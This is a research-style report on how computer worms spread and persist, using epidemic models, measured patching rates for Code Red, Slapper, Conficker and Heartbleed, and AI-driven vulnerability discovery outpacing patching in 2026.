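Take b = 0.1% a day, which means that a machine lasts a little under three years, and let owners patch 1% of the pool a day. The pool settles at 9%. That is below the slow worm's threshold of 15%, so the slow worm dies out. It is well above Code Red's 2.3%, so Code Red becomes endemic. Setting both equations to zero gives the share of machines that stay infected:

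i = b/(γ + b) − (b + μ)/k

For Code Red this is 0.07%, or about 270 of 360,000 machines. Together, those 270 would try every address on the internet about once a month, so a new unpatched server would last about a month on average before the worm found it. Removing the last copies would require patching about 4.2% of the pool a day, four times as fast.

While the worm is endemic, extra patching reduces the number of infected machines but not the size of the vulnerable pool. At this equilibrium, s stays at the threshold whatever the value of μ, because the worm infects the machines that owners do not patch. The worm disappears only when μ is high enough for patching alone to keep the pool below the threshold.

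### A 2026 model with relapse

Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *Internet malware propagation*, combine these complications in a model of malware spreading among internet-connected devices such as cameras and household appliances. New devices join with their default passwords, old ones drop out, and an infected device takes some time to start infecting others. Patched and recovered devices lose their protection at a rate of about 0.4% per unit of time, which they call relapse. They prove that an endemic balance exists if the malware's reproduction number is above 1 but not if it is below 1. They checked the stability of this balance only numerically, for one set of rates.

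They then simulated four policies on a billion devices, one of which was infected at the start. Each measure a policy used ran at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The last column, calculated from their formula, gives the number of devices that one infected device infects in the long run.

| Policy | Infected devices in the simulation | Devices infected by each infected device |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | up to 800 million | 170 |
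| Patching only | hundreds of millions | 88 |
| Cleaning only | about 100,000 | 0.7 |
| Both | fewer than 150 | 0.35 |

(The threshold quantity that Ghosh and Kumar report is the square root of the number in the last column, because their method counts becoming infected and becoming infectious as two separate steps. The threshold is 1 either way.)

With cleaning alone, the malware spreads at first because all billion devices start out vulnerable, then fades as owners secure them. With patching alone, it never fades in this model. Even at the maximum patching rate of 1, each infected device would infect about 17 others. This is because, as in Case 1, nobody cleans infected devices, so each one spreads the malware until it wears out, after 2,500 units of time on average.

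However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to patching. In all four runs, owners already reset about 10% of vulnerable devices per unit of time without being told to, so the patching policy only doubles an existing effort, while the cleaning policy starts from nothing. Ghosh and Kumar also found that the cheapest mix of measures puts 89% of the effort into cleaning and 11% into patching, but they describe the costs they used as hypothetical.

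They also fitted the model to real counts from a dataset of Windows malware, but this fit does not test these findings and cannot show whether cleaning works better than patching. The dataset had no information on patching or cleaning, and they let the infection rate vary from week to week to absorb the effects of whatever the defenders had done.

### Worms that spread along connections

Random scanning lets any infected machine reach any other, but a worm that travels through address books, office networks or short-range radio can reach only the machines its host is connected to. Its threshold therefore depends on the shape of the network as well as on the rates.

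The network can be written as a table of zeros and ones, called its adjacency matrix, in which a one marks two machines with a direct connection. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ, measures how well the network carries an infection. In a network where every machine has d connections, λ is simply d. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, proved that an infection dies out if

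λ·β/δ < 1

where β is the infection rate along a single connection and δ is the rate at which owners clean infected machines. The same condition holds whether cleaned machines become vulnerable again, stay immune for good or lose their immunity after a while. In the terms used above, λ·β plays the part of k. When machines also receive patches that later stop protecting them, Prakash and colleagues find that the left side shrinks in proportion to the share of machines that remain vulnerable. This is the s in s < γ/k again.

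A worm is harder to clear from a network with uneven connections than the average number of connections suggests. Lee and colleagues note that λ is at least the square root of the highest number of connections of any machine. A hub with 10,000 connections therefore makes λ at least 100, even if the average machine has only ten. In networks where a few machines have very many connections, λ grows with the network, and the infection rate needed for an epidemic falls towards zero.

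Lee and colleagues consider the condition nearly impossible to meet in practice. Their example is a random network of 2,000 machines with λ of about 16, half of them infected at the start. With an infection rate of 0.06, the infection died out when the cleaning rate was 1 and persisted when it was 0.8. They object that cleaning has to be 16 times as strong as infection. This is less demanding than it sounds, because 0.06 is the rate along one connection and an average machine has about 16 of them. Its total rate of infecting others is close to 1, so the condition amounts to the familiar one that R must be below 1. Their stronger objection is that there may be no patch to install for days, weeks or longer, and during that time the SI model, which has no cleaning, is a better description.

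In networks like these, Prakash and colleagues recommend first patching the machines whose removal lowers λ most. These are often the hubs, but a machine with few connections can matter as much if it links two dense groups. This advice does not apply to a worm that scans at random, since every vulnerable machine is an equally likely target. Patching machines with fast connections first could still help against such a worm, because those machines would scan fastest if infected.

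In a finite population, even a worm above these thresholds must eventually die out, because by chance every infected machine could be clean at the same moment. Lee and colleagues explain that in a large network this would take so long that it never happens in practice.

### Patches that race the worm

A constant patching rate is a fair description of owners who install updates in their own time. Some researchers have asked what would happen if patches could spread from machine to machine, as the worm does. Let q be the patched share and p the rate at which each patched machine passes the patch on. Worm and patch draw on the same pool:

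di/dt = k·i·s

dq/dt = p·q·s

The logarithm of i grows at a rate of k·s and that of q at p·s, so at every moment

ln(i/i0)/k = ln(q/q0)/p

If a worm and a patch start on the same number of machines and spread equally fast, each ends up with half of the machines. If both start on 1 machine in 100,000 and the patch spreads twice as fast, the worm ends up with only 0.3%. But if the worm has already reached 1% of the machines when the patch starts on 1 in 100,000, the worm ends up with 92%, even though the patch spreads twice as fast. Code Red took less than four hours to spread from 1 machine in 100,000 to 1%.

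Vojnovic and Ganesh were more optimistic about automatic patching. In their model, the patch rate needed to keep the outbreak below a given size grows only with the logarithm of the number of servers that distribute alerts, so a large distribution system needs only slightly faster patching than a small one. They considered automatic patching feasible provided that worms cannot scan too fast. That condition is important, since Slammer spread more than a hundred times as fast as Code Red. Vojnovic and Ganesh derived their results analytically and supported them with simulations.

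*Optimal Patching in Clustered Malware Epidemics* (Eshghi, Khouzani and colleagues, 2014) includes a factor between 0 and 1 for how well a patch works on infected machines. At 0 the patch only protects healthy machines, and at 1 it cures infected machines as reliably as it protects healthy ones. In this model, the schedule that minimizes the combined burden of malware damage and the network capacity that patches use always starts patching at full speed. It then either stops abruptly or tapers off, depending on how the burden on the network grows with patching speed.

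Teixeira, Echegoyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of defensive and malicious worm co-propagation across networked systems*, modelled a defensive worm that notifies a machine's owner, waits, and patches the machine itself only if the owner does nothing. One unit of time in their model is the period for which the defensive worm stays active on a machine. If the malicious worm infects one machine per unit of time, a defensive worm that never waits must spread more than twice as fast as the malicious worm to prevent an outbreak entirely. If it waits about one unit, and owners respond at the same pace, their formula requires it to spread more than six times as fast.

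Teixeira and colleagues conclude that such a worm works only if it behaves intrusively, and they suggest coordinated automatic updates as a safer way to get similar protection. They assumed in their model that patched machines are completely immune, and they had no outbreak data to check it against. In one real case, Welchia, a worm released to counter Blaster, quickly destabilised important parts of the internet, according to Eshghi and colleagues.

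### Owners who never clean

Most of these models give every machine the same cleaning rate, but owners differ in how quickly they clean their machines. The threshold depends on the average time a machine stays infected, and a small group of neglectful owners can raise that average a great deal. Suppose 95% of owners clean a machine infected with Code Red after a day and the other 5% take 100 days. The average is then about six days, so R is about six times as high as it would be if every owner took a day, and the pool has to shrink to 0.4% of its original size instead of 2.3%.

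Patching may make this problem worse as it proceeds. Owners who patch promptly are probably also the ones who notice and remove infections. As their machines leave the pool, those that remain increasingly belong to people who do neither, so the threshold falls as the pool shrinks. Eshghi and colleagues allow groups of machines to have different patching and infection rates, but they used this to work out the best policy in theory. None of the models described here has been fitted to data on how long individual owners leave their machines both unpatched and infected, so the size of this effect is unknown.

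## How fast are vulnerable machines patched, and can that outrun a worm?

Owners install patches quickly at first and then almost stop. For the vulnerabilities researchers have tracked, many owners patched within days or weeks, but about 6% to 60% of the vulnerable machines were still exposed a month or more later. None of the measured rates was fast enough to overtake Code Red once it was spreading, and Slammer would have left defenders about two minutes. Patching therefore helps mainly when it is done before a worm appears.

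### Half-life and the unpatched remainder

If owners patch a constant share μ of the vulnerable machines per unit of time, the vulnerable pool halves every ln 2 / μ. That time is its half-life. Measured pools follow this rule only for a while, and a better description is

V(t) = A·e^(−Bt) + C

where V is the percentage of machines still vulnerable after t days. A is the percentage whose owners are going to patch, B is the rate at which they do it, and C is the remainder whose owners do nothing. The half-life ln 2 / B applies only to A. Quoted alone, it suggests that the pool will empty, when in fact it shrinks towards C.

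Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, fitted this curve to 891 web servers that used OpenSSL, free software for encrypted connections. Rescorla found the servers through a search engine and began probing them within hours of the announcement of a serious hole on 30 July 2002. The fix came out the same day, and the main suppliers of open-source operating systems had their own versions ready within two days. After one day, 16% of the servers had the fix, and after two weeks just under a third did. The curve was almost flat by the third week, and 60% of the servers were still vulnerable on day 27. The fitted values were A = 36, B = 0.11 and C = 60, which gives a half-life of about six days among the owners who patched.

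Rescorla had expected these administrators to do better than average, since they had chosen to run security software and mostly used Unix systems, whose administrators had a reputation for experience. But nearly 60% of the servers were still vulnerable on 13 September, when a worm called Slapper began to spread through the hole. A second wave of patching followed, and its fitted curve levels off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. Rescorla inferred that there were three groups of roughly equal size: owners who patch when a hole becomes known, owners who wait until somebody exploits it, and owners who never patch. Waiting is reasonable if the worm is slow, but it amounts to not patching if the worm infects most of its victims in a day.

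### Code Red, Conficker and Heartbleed

Moore and colleagues ran a similar survey after Code Red. Every day from 24 July to 28 August 2001, they checked a random 10,000 of the 359,000 addresses the worm had infected on 19 July to see whether each server had the patch. Microsoft had published the patch on 26 June, so these owners had gone 23 days without installing it when the worm infected their servers. In the last week of July the patched share grew by about 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return on 1 August. If that means 1.5 percentage points, the unpatched share was halving about once a month.

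The worm returned, and the patched share then rose from 32% to 64%. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) estimated that most hosts took 16 days to close the hole. Sixteen days after 19 July is 4 August, so much of the rise probably came within days of the worm's return. On 14 August, 66% of the surveyed servers in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 60% in the United States and 13% in China.

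These shares are rough because between 20% and 81% of the connection attempts timed out in the ten domains with the most infections. A timeout could mean a filter, a server that its owner had switched off, or a different machine at the old address.

The figures on patching the hole that Conficker used come from security firms that scanned their customers' machines. In *Conficker Worm* (2009), Qualys estimated that 30% of machines were unpatched, based on scans of more than 9 million addresses, some scanned more than once. APH Networks' *1 in 3 Windows PCs vulnerable to worm attack* quotes Qualys's technology chief as saying that fewer than half of the machines lacked the patch after about 30 days, and that the unpatched share then fell more slowly. That share therefore first halved in less than a month, and at the later pace it would have taken more than two months to halve again.

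The unpatched share in Qualys's scans fell from about 35% to 20% around 1 April 2009, when one version of Conficker was due to check for new instructions, SC Magazine reported. That 35% is higher than January's 30%, so the scans cannot have covered the same mix of machines. Sophos, another security firm, found only 10% to 11% unpatched among its business users in the same months, according to Packet Storm. Owners who pay for scans probably patch faster than others, so the share across all Windows machines may have been higher than either firm's figure.

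The fastest patching in this report followed the disclosure of Heartbleed, another hole in OpenSSL, on 7 April 2014. Heartbleed let outsiders read a server's memory but not run programs there, so a worm could not have spread through it directly. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the million most popular websites and estimated that 24% to 55% of those offering encrypted connections were vulnerable at first. Two days later the share was 11.5%, which implies a half-life of between one and two days. By then, the 100 most popular sites had all patched.

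After two weeks the decline nearly stopped. Of the sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 27% remained so a month after the announcement. On 4 June, 3.1% of all the sites were vulnerable, which is again 27% of the figure for 9 April. Errata Security's *300k servers vulnerable to Heartbleed one month later* (2014) reports whole-internet scans that fit this pattern less closely. The number of vulnerable systems fell from 600,000 to 318,239 in a month, but the second scan reached only 22 million systems, compared with 28 million in the first, possibly because networks had begun to block the scans. The vulnerable share of the systems reached fell by about a third. A later scan still found 309,197 vulnerable systems, according to HotHardware's *Over 300,000 Web Servers Still Vulnerable to the Heartbleed Bug*.

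Whether a worm can persist depends more on the remainder than on the half-life. The last column below applies the previous section's threshold to each remainder, using the reproduction number for a fully vulnerable pool and assuming that owners patch machines as they clean them.

| Hole | Machines observed | Share still unpatched | Reproduction number that this share could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
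| OpenSSL, before Slapper | 891 web servers | 60% after 27 days | below 1.7 |
| OpenSSL, after Slapper | the same servers | about 32% (projected) | below 3.1 |
| Code Red's | servers infected on 19 July 2001 | 36% in August | below 2.8 |
| Conficker's | Qualys customers | 30% after about three months | below 3.3 |
| Heartbleed | popular websites | 6% to 13% of the original pool after eight weeks | below 8 to 18 |

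Code Red's reproduction number of 43 (with daily cleaning) is far above all of these values, and even the hypothetical slow worm, at 6.9, would have survived the patching in every row except the last.

### Hosting companies and neglected machines

Much of the difference between fast and slow patching comes from companies that run many servers. In Rescorla's sample, 71% of the servers in small networks were still vulnerable on day 27, compared with 15% at the largest hosting company. Another hosting company patched nothing until Slapper appeared and then patched everything. Two days after the Heartbleed announcement, ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable web servers on the internet. On 22 and 23 April a few of these networks patched most of their machines, and the share of servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in 24 hours. A single administrator can patch thousands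 of machines at once, which is a strong practical argument for central or automatic updates.

Operators also respond to direct warnings. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable. They sent the warnings in two waves and used the operators who had not yet been warned as a comparison group. The warned operators patched at a 47% higher rate.

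Warnings help less with machines that nobody maintains. The best predictor of patching in Rescorla's study was whether the server had been up to date beforehand. About 70% of servers with the newest version of OpenSSL got the fix within four weeks, and none with the oldest versions did. Heartbleed also affected printers, security cameras, storage devices, firewalls and a cash-register system. A device whose maker issues no patch stays vulnerable until somebody disconnects, shields or replaces it. If such devices make up more than 2.3% of the pool, patching the rest cannot end an outbreak of a worm as fast as Code Red unless owners clean infected machines in less than a day.

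### The time between a patch and an attack

Patches were available 23 days before the main version of Code Red appeared, 29 days before Conficker and 45 days before Slapper. Slammer appeared about six months after a researcher found the vulnerability it used, and Microsoft had published a patch before the vulnerability became public. Even after that delay, Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines that were still vulnerable.

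Durumeric and colleagues found that attempts to exploit Heartbleed began less than 24 hours after its announcement and eventually came from almost 700 sources. They found no sign of attacks before the announcement in traffic records from four networks. These attacks didn't require a worm, so the delay is a lower limit on the time an attacker needs rather than a typical figure.

A delay between a vulnerability's announcement and a worm's release helps defenders most where owners patch thoroughly. On the OpenSSL curve of 2002, 84% of the original pool would still have been vulnerable one day after the announcement, and 60% a month later. A worm released on the earlier date would therefore have spread 1.4 times as fast, but a worm released on either date could have persisted unless its reproduction number was very low. On the Heartbleed curve, 45% to 70% of the original pool would still have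 been vulnerable after a day, and 6% to 13% after eight weeks.

Software companies usually keep the details of a security hole private so that owners can patch first. Anthropic, an AI company whose search for software flaws is described below, gives the convention as 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if that comes sooner. Rescorla's figures suggest that 45 days is enough time for owners who intend to patch, since at a half-life of six days fewer than 1% of them would still be unpatched, but no delay helps owners who never patch. Rescorla concluded that publishers should release full details within a month or not at all.

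### How quickly defenders would have had to react

Once a worm is spreading, owners have hours at most to patch. Halving the Code Red outbreak would have required the number of unpatched machines to fall by half about every eight hours from the first infection. For popular websites after Heartbleed, that took one to two days. Patching during the Code Red outbreak was also risky. The 359,000 infected machines each tried about six addresses a second, enough to reach every address on the internet roughly every half hour, and Moore and colleagues report that many servers caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

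The *Internet Quarantine* simulations measured how much time a faster defence would have had. The simulated worm had 360,000 vulnerable machines to infect, and each copy made 10 attempts a second. Every healthy machine was assumed to start blocking the worm at the same moment. The results for this kind of filtering also apply to patching, because a perfect filter stops new infections just as an instant patch of every healthy machine would. Moore, Shannon and colleagues ran each case at least 100 times and reported the outcome that 95% of the runs did not exceed.

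To keep infections below 1% of the pool, defenders had to react within two hours if they could recognise the worm's traffic by its content. The simulated worm spread about 1.7 times as fast as the one that fits the real outbreak, so the real limit was probably a little over three hours. If defenders could only block the addresses of machines already known to be infected, they had to react within 20 minutes. A copy of the simulated worm took about that long to find a new victim, so any slower reaction let the reproduction number exceed 1.

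Incomplete coverage weakened the defence considerably. With a two-hour reaction time and filters at the edges of three-quarters of all networks, the worm still reached more than a quarter of its targets within a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the infected share below 5%. But against a worm that made 100 infection attempts a second, even filters at the 100 best-connected providers could not keep that share below 18%, no matter how fast they reacted. Enough copies still reached victims through the few unfiltered routes.

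One of the simulated worms spread at almost the same speed as Slammer, which was not itself simulated. Each copy made 1,000 tries a second against 360,000 vulnerable machines and infected about 5 others a minute at first, compared with about 4.2 for Slammer. Containing the simulated worm required a reaction within two minutes, and sites set up filters against Slammer far too late to meet that limit. Moore and colleagues estimate that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, so people would have been too slow to contain it even if owners had patched nearly three-quarters of the vulnerable machines.

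### Could automatic patches be fast enough?

Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, compared two ways of distributing a patch to machines that all request it as soon as it exists. In one, a fixed group of servers sends out the copies, and in the other, each patched machine passes the patch on to others. In their model, the patch closes the hole and removes the worm, and only a few machines are infected when the patch appears.

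Against a worm like Code Red, a fixed set of servers fails because it sends patches at a constant rate while the worm grows exponentially. Shakkottai and Srikant modeled servers that could each send 300 patches in the time one infected machine takes to infect another. The worm still reached about 200,000 of 360,000 machines after seven hours, and removing it took about 25 hours. When patched machines passed the patch on at only twice the worm's speed, infections peaked at around 1,000 and the outbreak ended in about five hours.

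The peak in their model grows roughly as N^(1/a), where N is the number of machines and a is the speed of the patch divided by the speed of the worm. For 360,000 machines, that is about 5,000 when a is 1.5, 600 when a is 2 and 70 when a is 3. If the patch is no faster than the worm, the peak is a fixed share of all machines. Slowing the worm lowers the peak as much as speeding up the patch by the same factor, so they suggest combining peer-to-peer patching with limits on how many new connections a machine can open.

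Under this formula, defenders facing a worm as fast as Slammer would have about two minutes to reach every machine with a patch that spreads twice as fast. Most patches are far larger than Slammer's 404 bytes, so a patch probably could not have spread faster than the worm on the same congested networks.

The model also assumes that every machine requests the patch at once, whereas 60% of Rescorla's servers were still unpatched after four weeks. Automatic updates can remove much of that delay, but only for machines that accept them and only once a patch exists. Moore, Shannon and colleagues wrote in 2003 that designing and testing a patch usually took days. Automatic patching can therefore prevent an outbreak if the patch comes before the worm, and it can help end a slow outbreak. It is unlikely to overtake a fast worm that exploits a vulnerability with no existing patch.

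### The cost of hurried patching

A patch written in a hurry can be faulty, as the OpenSSL fix of July 2002 was. It closed the hole that Slapper later used, but some of its new safety checks shut the program down when they detected invalid data, so an outsider could crash a patched server by sending it such data. The developers replaced those checks in a new version on 8 August, but it had trouble compiling, so they issued another a day later.

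Most owners who had installed the first fix did not install the later one. On day 27, fewer than 5% of Rescorla's servers had the final version. The crash was a smaller danger than the original hole, so hurrying was probably right, but Rescorla concluded that "users have a limited appetite for security fixes" and that the first fix should be complete. Sending updates automatically to every machine would have spread both the protection and the fault faster.

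Owners who delay a patch for fear that it is faulty can sometimes take a safer measure. In 2002, most administrators could have protected a server by switching off an obsolete protocol in its settings, without installing new code and with little effect on visitors. No more than ten of the 891 servers studied appear to have had it switched off at any one time. More than 90% of the suppliers' warnings did not mention that only servers with the protocol switched on were vulnerable.

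### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

All of these curves start when a patch exists. In 2026, AI models began to find flaws far faster than programmers could patch them. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Mostly Serious, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of these flaws when Anthropic published its technical account.

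Progress in patching open-source software has been slow since then, at least by the public count. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, identified the bottleneck as people's capacity to check and report flaws and to write and distribute patches. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these findings.

| Date (2026) | Flaws found | Made public | Marked fixed |
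|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | not given here | not given here |
| Early September | 26,153 | 2,736 | 202 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 7,349 | 217 |

The September figures come from Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and the November ones from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In two months the model added nearly 12,000 findings while maintainers completed 15 more fixes. By November maintainers had fixed 0.6% of all findings and 3% of the public ones.

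The count exaggerates the danger from worms. It includes flaws of every severity, and in May Anthropic rated only 6,202 of the 23,019 as high or critical. A worm needs something more specific, a flaw that can be exploited over a network without a user's help. By November, Anthropic had also marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic.

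The count also misses many repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source projects, so it omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Disclosure delays hide some open-source work too, but they cannot explain the whole gap, because most of the findings from May were more than five months old by November and still not public. Maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not heard about, and in September Anthropic listed only 2,096 of its 26,153 findings as reported to them.

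In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to judge its figures. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, the unfixed flaws are more dangerous, because attackers could find them with other models.

Companies that control their own software have a better record. Anthropic reported that by May, a new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Each update permanently fixes those flaws on every machine that installs it. Because one release can carry all the patches, five times as many need not mean five times as much work for owners. But a larger release changes more code, which gives cautious owners more to test before they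 install it.

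## What happened to worm populations after the patches came out?

Worm populations shrank after the patches came out, but usually much more slowly than owners patched, and some populations stopped shrinking. Conficker is the best-measured case. Within about a month, owners had patched the vulnerability it exploited on more than half of the machines Qualys scanned. But the number of infected machines rose or held steady for about two years, and then took about a year and a half to halve. Blaster's population halved in about 12 hours, but the decline soon stopped, and the worm was still scanning the internet a year later.

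### Conficker without its operators

Conficker is a good test of cleanup because its operators lost control of it early. Every day, infected machines tried to reach 250 new domains, and the operators needed to register only one to send instructions. From early 2009, the Conficker Working Group registered or blocked the domains first. Small mistakes by the group on two occasions in March let the operators update some machines to a version that used 50,000 domains a day. In April the operators used those machines to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people paid.

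*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), the main study of what happened to the infected machines, reports that police arrested several people connected with the fake antivirus sales in 2011. The sellers had probably paid the worm's operators to install their program, so the arrests may not have included the operators. Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* describes the worm's authors as still at large. By then they had long abandoned the worm. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) says that nobody used it for anything except the fake antivirus campaign.

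The Working Group directed many of the worm's domains to sinkholes, which recorded every machine that connected. Asghari and colleagues analysed these logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Microsoft had released all the relevant patches by early 2009, so the later counts mostly reflect how quickly people removed the worm. They also include new infections, because the worm kept spreading without its operators, partly through weak passwords and USB sticks.

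### Counting machines by their addresses

A sinkhole records internet addresses, but many providers regularly give their customers new ones, so one infected machine can appear under several addresses. The Conficker logs contain 223 million different addresses for 2009 alone, while estimates of the worm's peak are around 10 million machines.

The size of the error depends on how long the observer counts. Böck, Levin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, worked out a correction. If a machine keeps each address for a time d and an observer watches for a time T, then a machine that is always online appears under an average of

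(d + T)/d

addresses. When addresses change every 24 hours, a count over one hour is only about 4% too high. A count over one day is twice the true number, and a count over one week is eight times too high. Addresses in Germany typically changed daily, while Dutch customers could keep theirs for months. A weekly count would therefore have made Germany look much worse than the Netherlands even if both had the same number of infected machines.

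Böck and colleagues correct for this by measuring how long addresses last in each network. For two large populations of infected devices, Hajime and Mirai, their estimates over 28 days were 52% and 69% more accurate than the best earlier methods. Eight years earlier, Asghari and colleagues had used a simpler method, averaging the number of different addresses seen in each hour.

An hourly count misses infected machines that are switched off or don't connect during that hour, so it is a poor estimate of the total. It is still a reasonable way to measure the rate of decline, because if the count is always a fifth of the infected population, both take the same time to halve. If infected machines gradually spent fewer hours online, however, the count would fall faster than the infected population.

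Asghari and colleagues left out India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where drops lasting several months suggested that networks were blocking the worm's connections. To remove the effects of sinkhole failures, they discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months. They then divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers. The final data covered 62 countries.

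Network telescopes and sinkholes miss different machines. Aben compared the two methods for 25 January 2009, when a sinkhole recorded 1.51 million addresses and a telescope recorded 1.27 million. Only 580,722 appeared in both. If each method had caught an independent random sample of infected addresses, the overlap would imply a total of about 3.3 million (1.51 million × 1.27 million / 580,722), and each method would have missed more than half.

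That total is only a rough guide, because the methods were not independent random samples. Some of the scanning came from other malware, and some machines may have changed address between contacting the sinkhole and scanning the telescope. Both effects make the estimate too high. But a firewall that blocked all outgoing traffic would have hidden a machine from both methods, which makes the estimate too low.

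van Eeten, Lone and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation*, describe the advantage of sinkholes as accuracy, since almost nothing connects to Conficker's domains except machines infected with Conficker. The drawback is that a sinkhole covers only one kind of malware. Data on suspicious behaviour, such as sending spam, covers many kinds of malware but includes more machines that are not infected.

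Different ways of counting explain much of the disagreement between published figures for Conficker. By early 2009, SRI International had counted more than 4.7 million addresses for the worm's first version, a running total of every address seen. *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* (Prince, 2009) reported that in April the security firm Kaspersky found just over 200,000 addresses in the network that connected machines with the newest version. That December, *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone* (DiMino, 2009), written for Shadowserver, a volunteer group that ran sinkholes, put the whole population at 6.5 million.

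Shadowserver warned that one address might not mean one infection, according to Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP*. In 2011, SecurityWeek took four million addresses a day to mean about two million infected PCs. The formula gives that ratio of two for machines whose addresses change daily, but it would be too large for countries where addresses last longer.

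### How fast Conficker shrank

Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve with two parts to each country's hourly counts. Before the peak, the curve is the S-shaped one from the SI model. After the peak, the count falls by a constant percentage each week:

infected(t) = H · e^(−D(t − tP))

H is the height of the peak, tP is the time when it occurs and D is the decay rate.

They also tried the SIR model, which fitted the data reasonably well. But it assumes that a cleaned machine never catches the worm again, and reinfection was a serious problem for some companies. For some countries, different combinations of rates fitted equally well, so they could not use those rates to compare how well countries cleaned up. The two-part curve matched the data more closely in almost every country.

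The median decay rate was 0.009 per week, a fall of 37% a year. The last column of this table assumes a constant rate.

| Country | Decay rate per week | Fall per year | Half-life | Time for a 99% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.005 | 23% | 139 weeks | 18 years |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 77 weeks | almost 10 years |
| Fast | 0.013 | 50% | 1 year | 6.6 years |

Nearly a million machines were still infected about six years after the Working Group began to sinkhole the worm.

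The decay rate is lower than the cleaning rate because new infections replace some of the cleaned machines. Conficker was still spreading, so owners in the median country must have cleaned or replaced more than 0.9% of infected machines a week. The average infection there lasted at most about 111 weeks. When infections last that long, a worm can survive if each copy infects just one other machine in about two years.

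In most countries the count peaked around the end of 2010, long after Microsoft issued the patches but before the arrests of mid-2011. Asghari and colleagues concluded that the worm had run out of machines it could infect. Countries where it grew faster tended to peak earlier, so an early peak was probably not a sign of good defence.

### Why some countries had more infections than others

At the peak, the hourly count ranged from 0.01% of broadband subscribers in some countries to more than 1% in others. Conficker infected Windows XP and Vista but not Windows 7, so part of the difference came from which versions people used. Asghari and colleagues therefore divided each country's peak by the share of computers running XP or Vista. The use of unlicensed software and a United Nations agency's index of access to information technology and the skills to use it together explained 78% of the remaining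 variation.

Among countries with the same technology index, those with a high rate of unlicensed software (one standard deviation above the mean) had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with a low rate (one standard deviation below). Countries with a low score on the technology index had peaks 2.2 times as high as those with a high score. One likely reason for the first result is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates, fearing that an update would disable their copy. But this is a comparison between countries, and the two factors are correlated, so it cannot show how much a campaign against unlicensed software would have reduced infections.

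The study's main question was whether national cleanup centres helped. Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had set up programmes that collected data on infected machines, told internet providers which customers were affected and helped those customers remove the malware. Countries with such centres did not clean up Conficker noticeably faster than the others. The difference in decay rates had a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least as large would often arise by chance.

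The test could easily have missed a modest effect from the centres, because one group had so few countries. Staff at the German centre said much of the country's response to Conficker took place before the centre opened in 2010. In the Netherlands, the share of infections found in the networks of consumer internet providers fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so those networks cleaned up faster than other Dutch networks. The two largest Dutch providers ran their own cleanup programmes.

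Asghari and colleagues found that in nearly all of these countries, most infections were in consumer networks. The centres' poor results therefore can't be explained by most infected machines belonging to businesses or universities they did not serve. Participants in the German and Dutch programmes also said they had sent Conficker data to the providers. The providers may have done little with it because the worm no longer seemed dangerous.

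But leaving such machines alone was risky. Over six weeks at the end of 2014, 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a program that stole login details, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses may have exaggerated the overlap, but a day-by-day comparison still found 6%.

Providers that contacted their customers had mixed results. Two in North America told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored the warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Infections at both peaked at relatively low levels, which the researchers took as evidence that the warnings helped, although two companies are too few to show this.

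Replacing an infected computer also removed the worm, but owners of infected computers did this less often than other owners. In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the share of people using Windows XP and Vista. An estimate based on the average replacement rate would therefore have overestimated how fast the worm disappeared.

### The worms of 2001 and 2003

Code Red survived its monthly stop date because copies on machines with inaccurate clocks kept spreading. On 1 August, these copies started a new outbreak. Staniford and colleagues estimated that it spread at 0.7 infections per hour, compared with 1.8 in July.

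A scanning worm's spread rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable servers, so that number must have fallen to a little under 40% of its July level in 11 days. The daily survey by Moore and colleagues suggests a slower decline, since only about a third of the servers surveyed had the patch when the worm returned. Some owners may have protected their servers without patching, by disconnecting them or putting them behind filters. Even with fewer vulnerable servers, one copy of the worm could become 1,000 in about ten hours.

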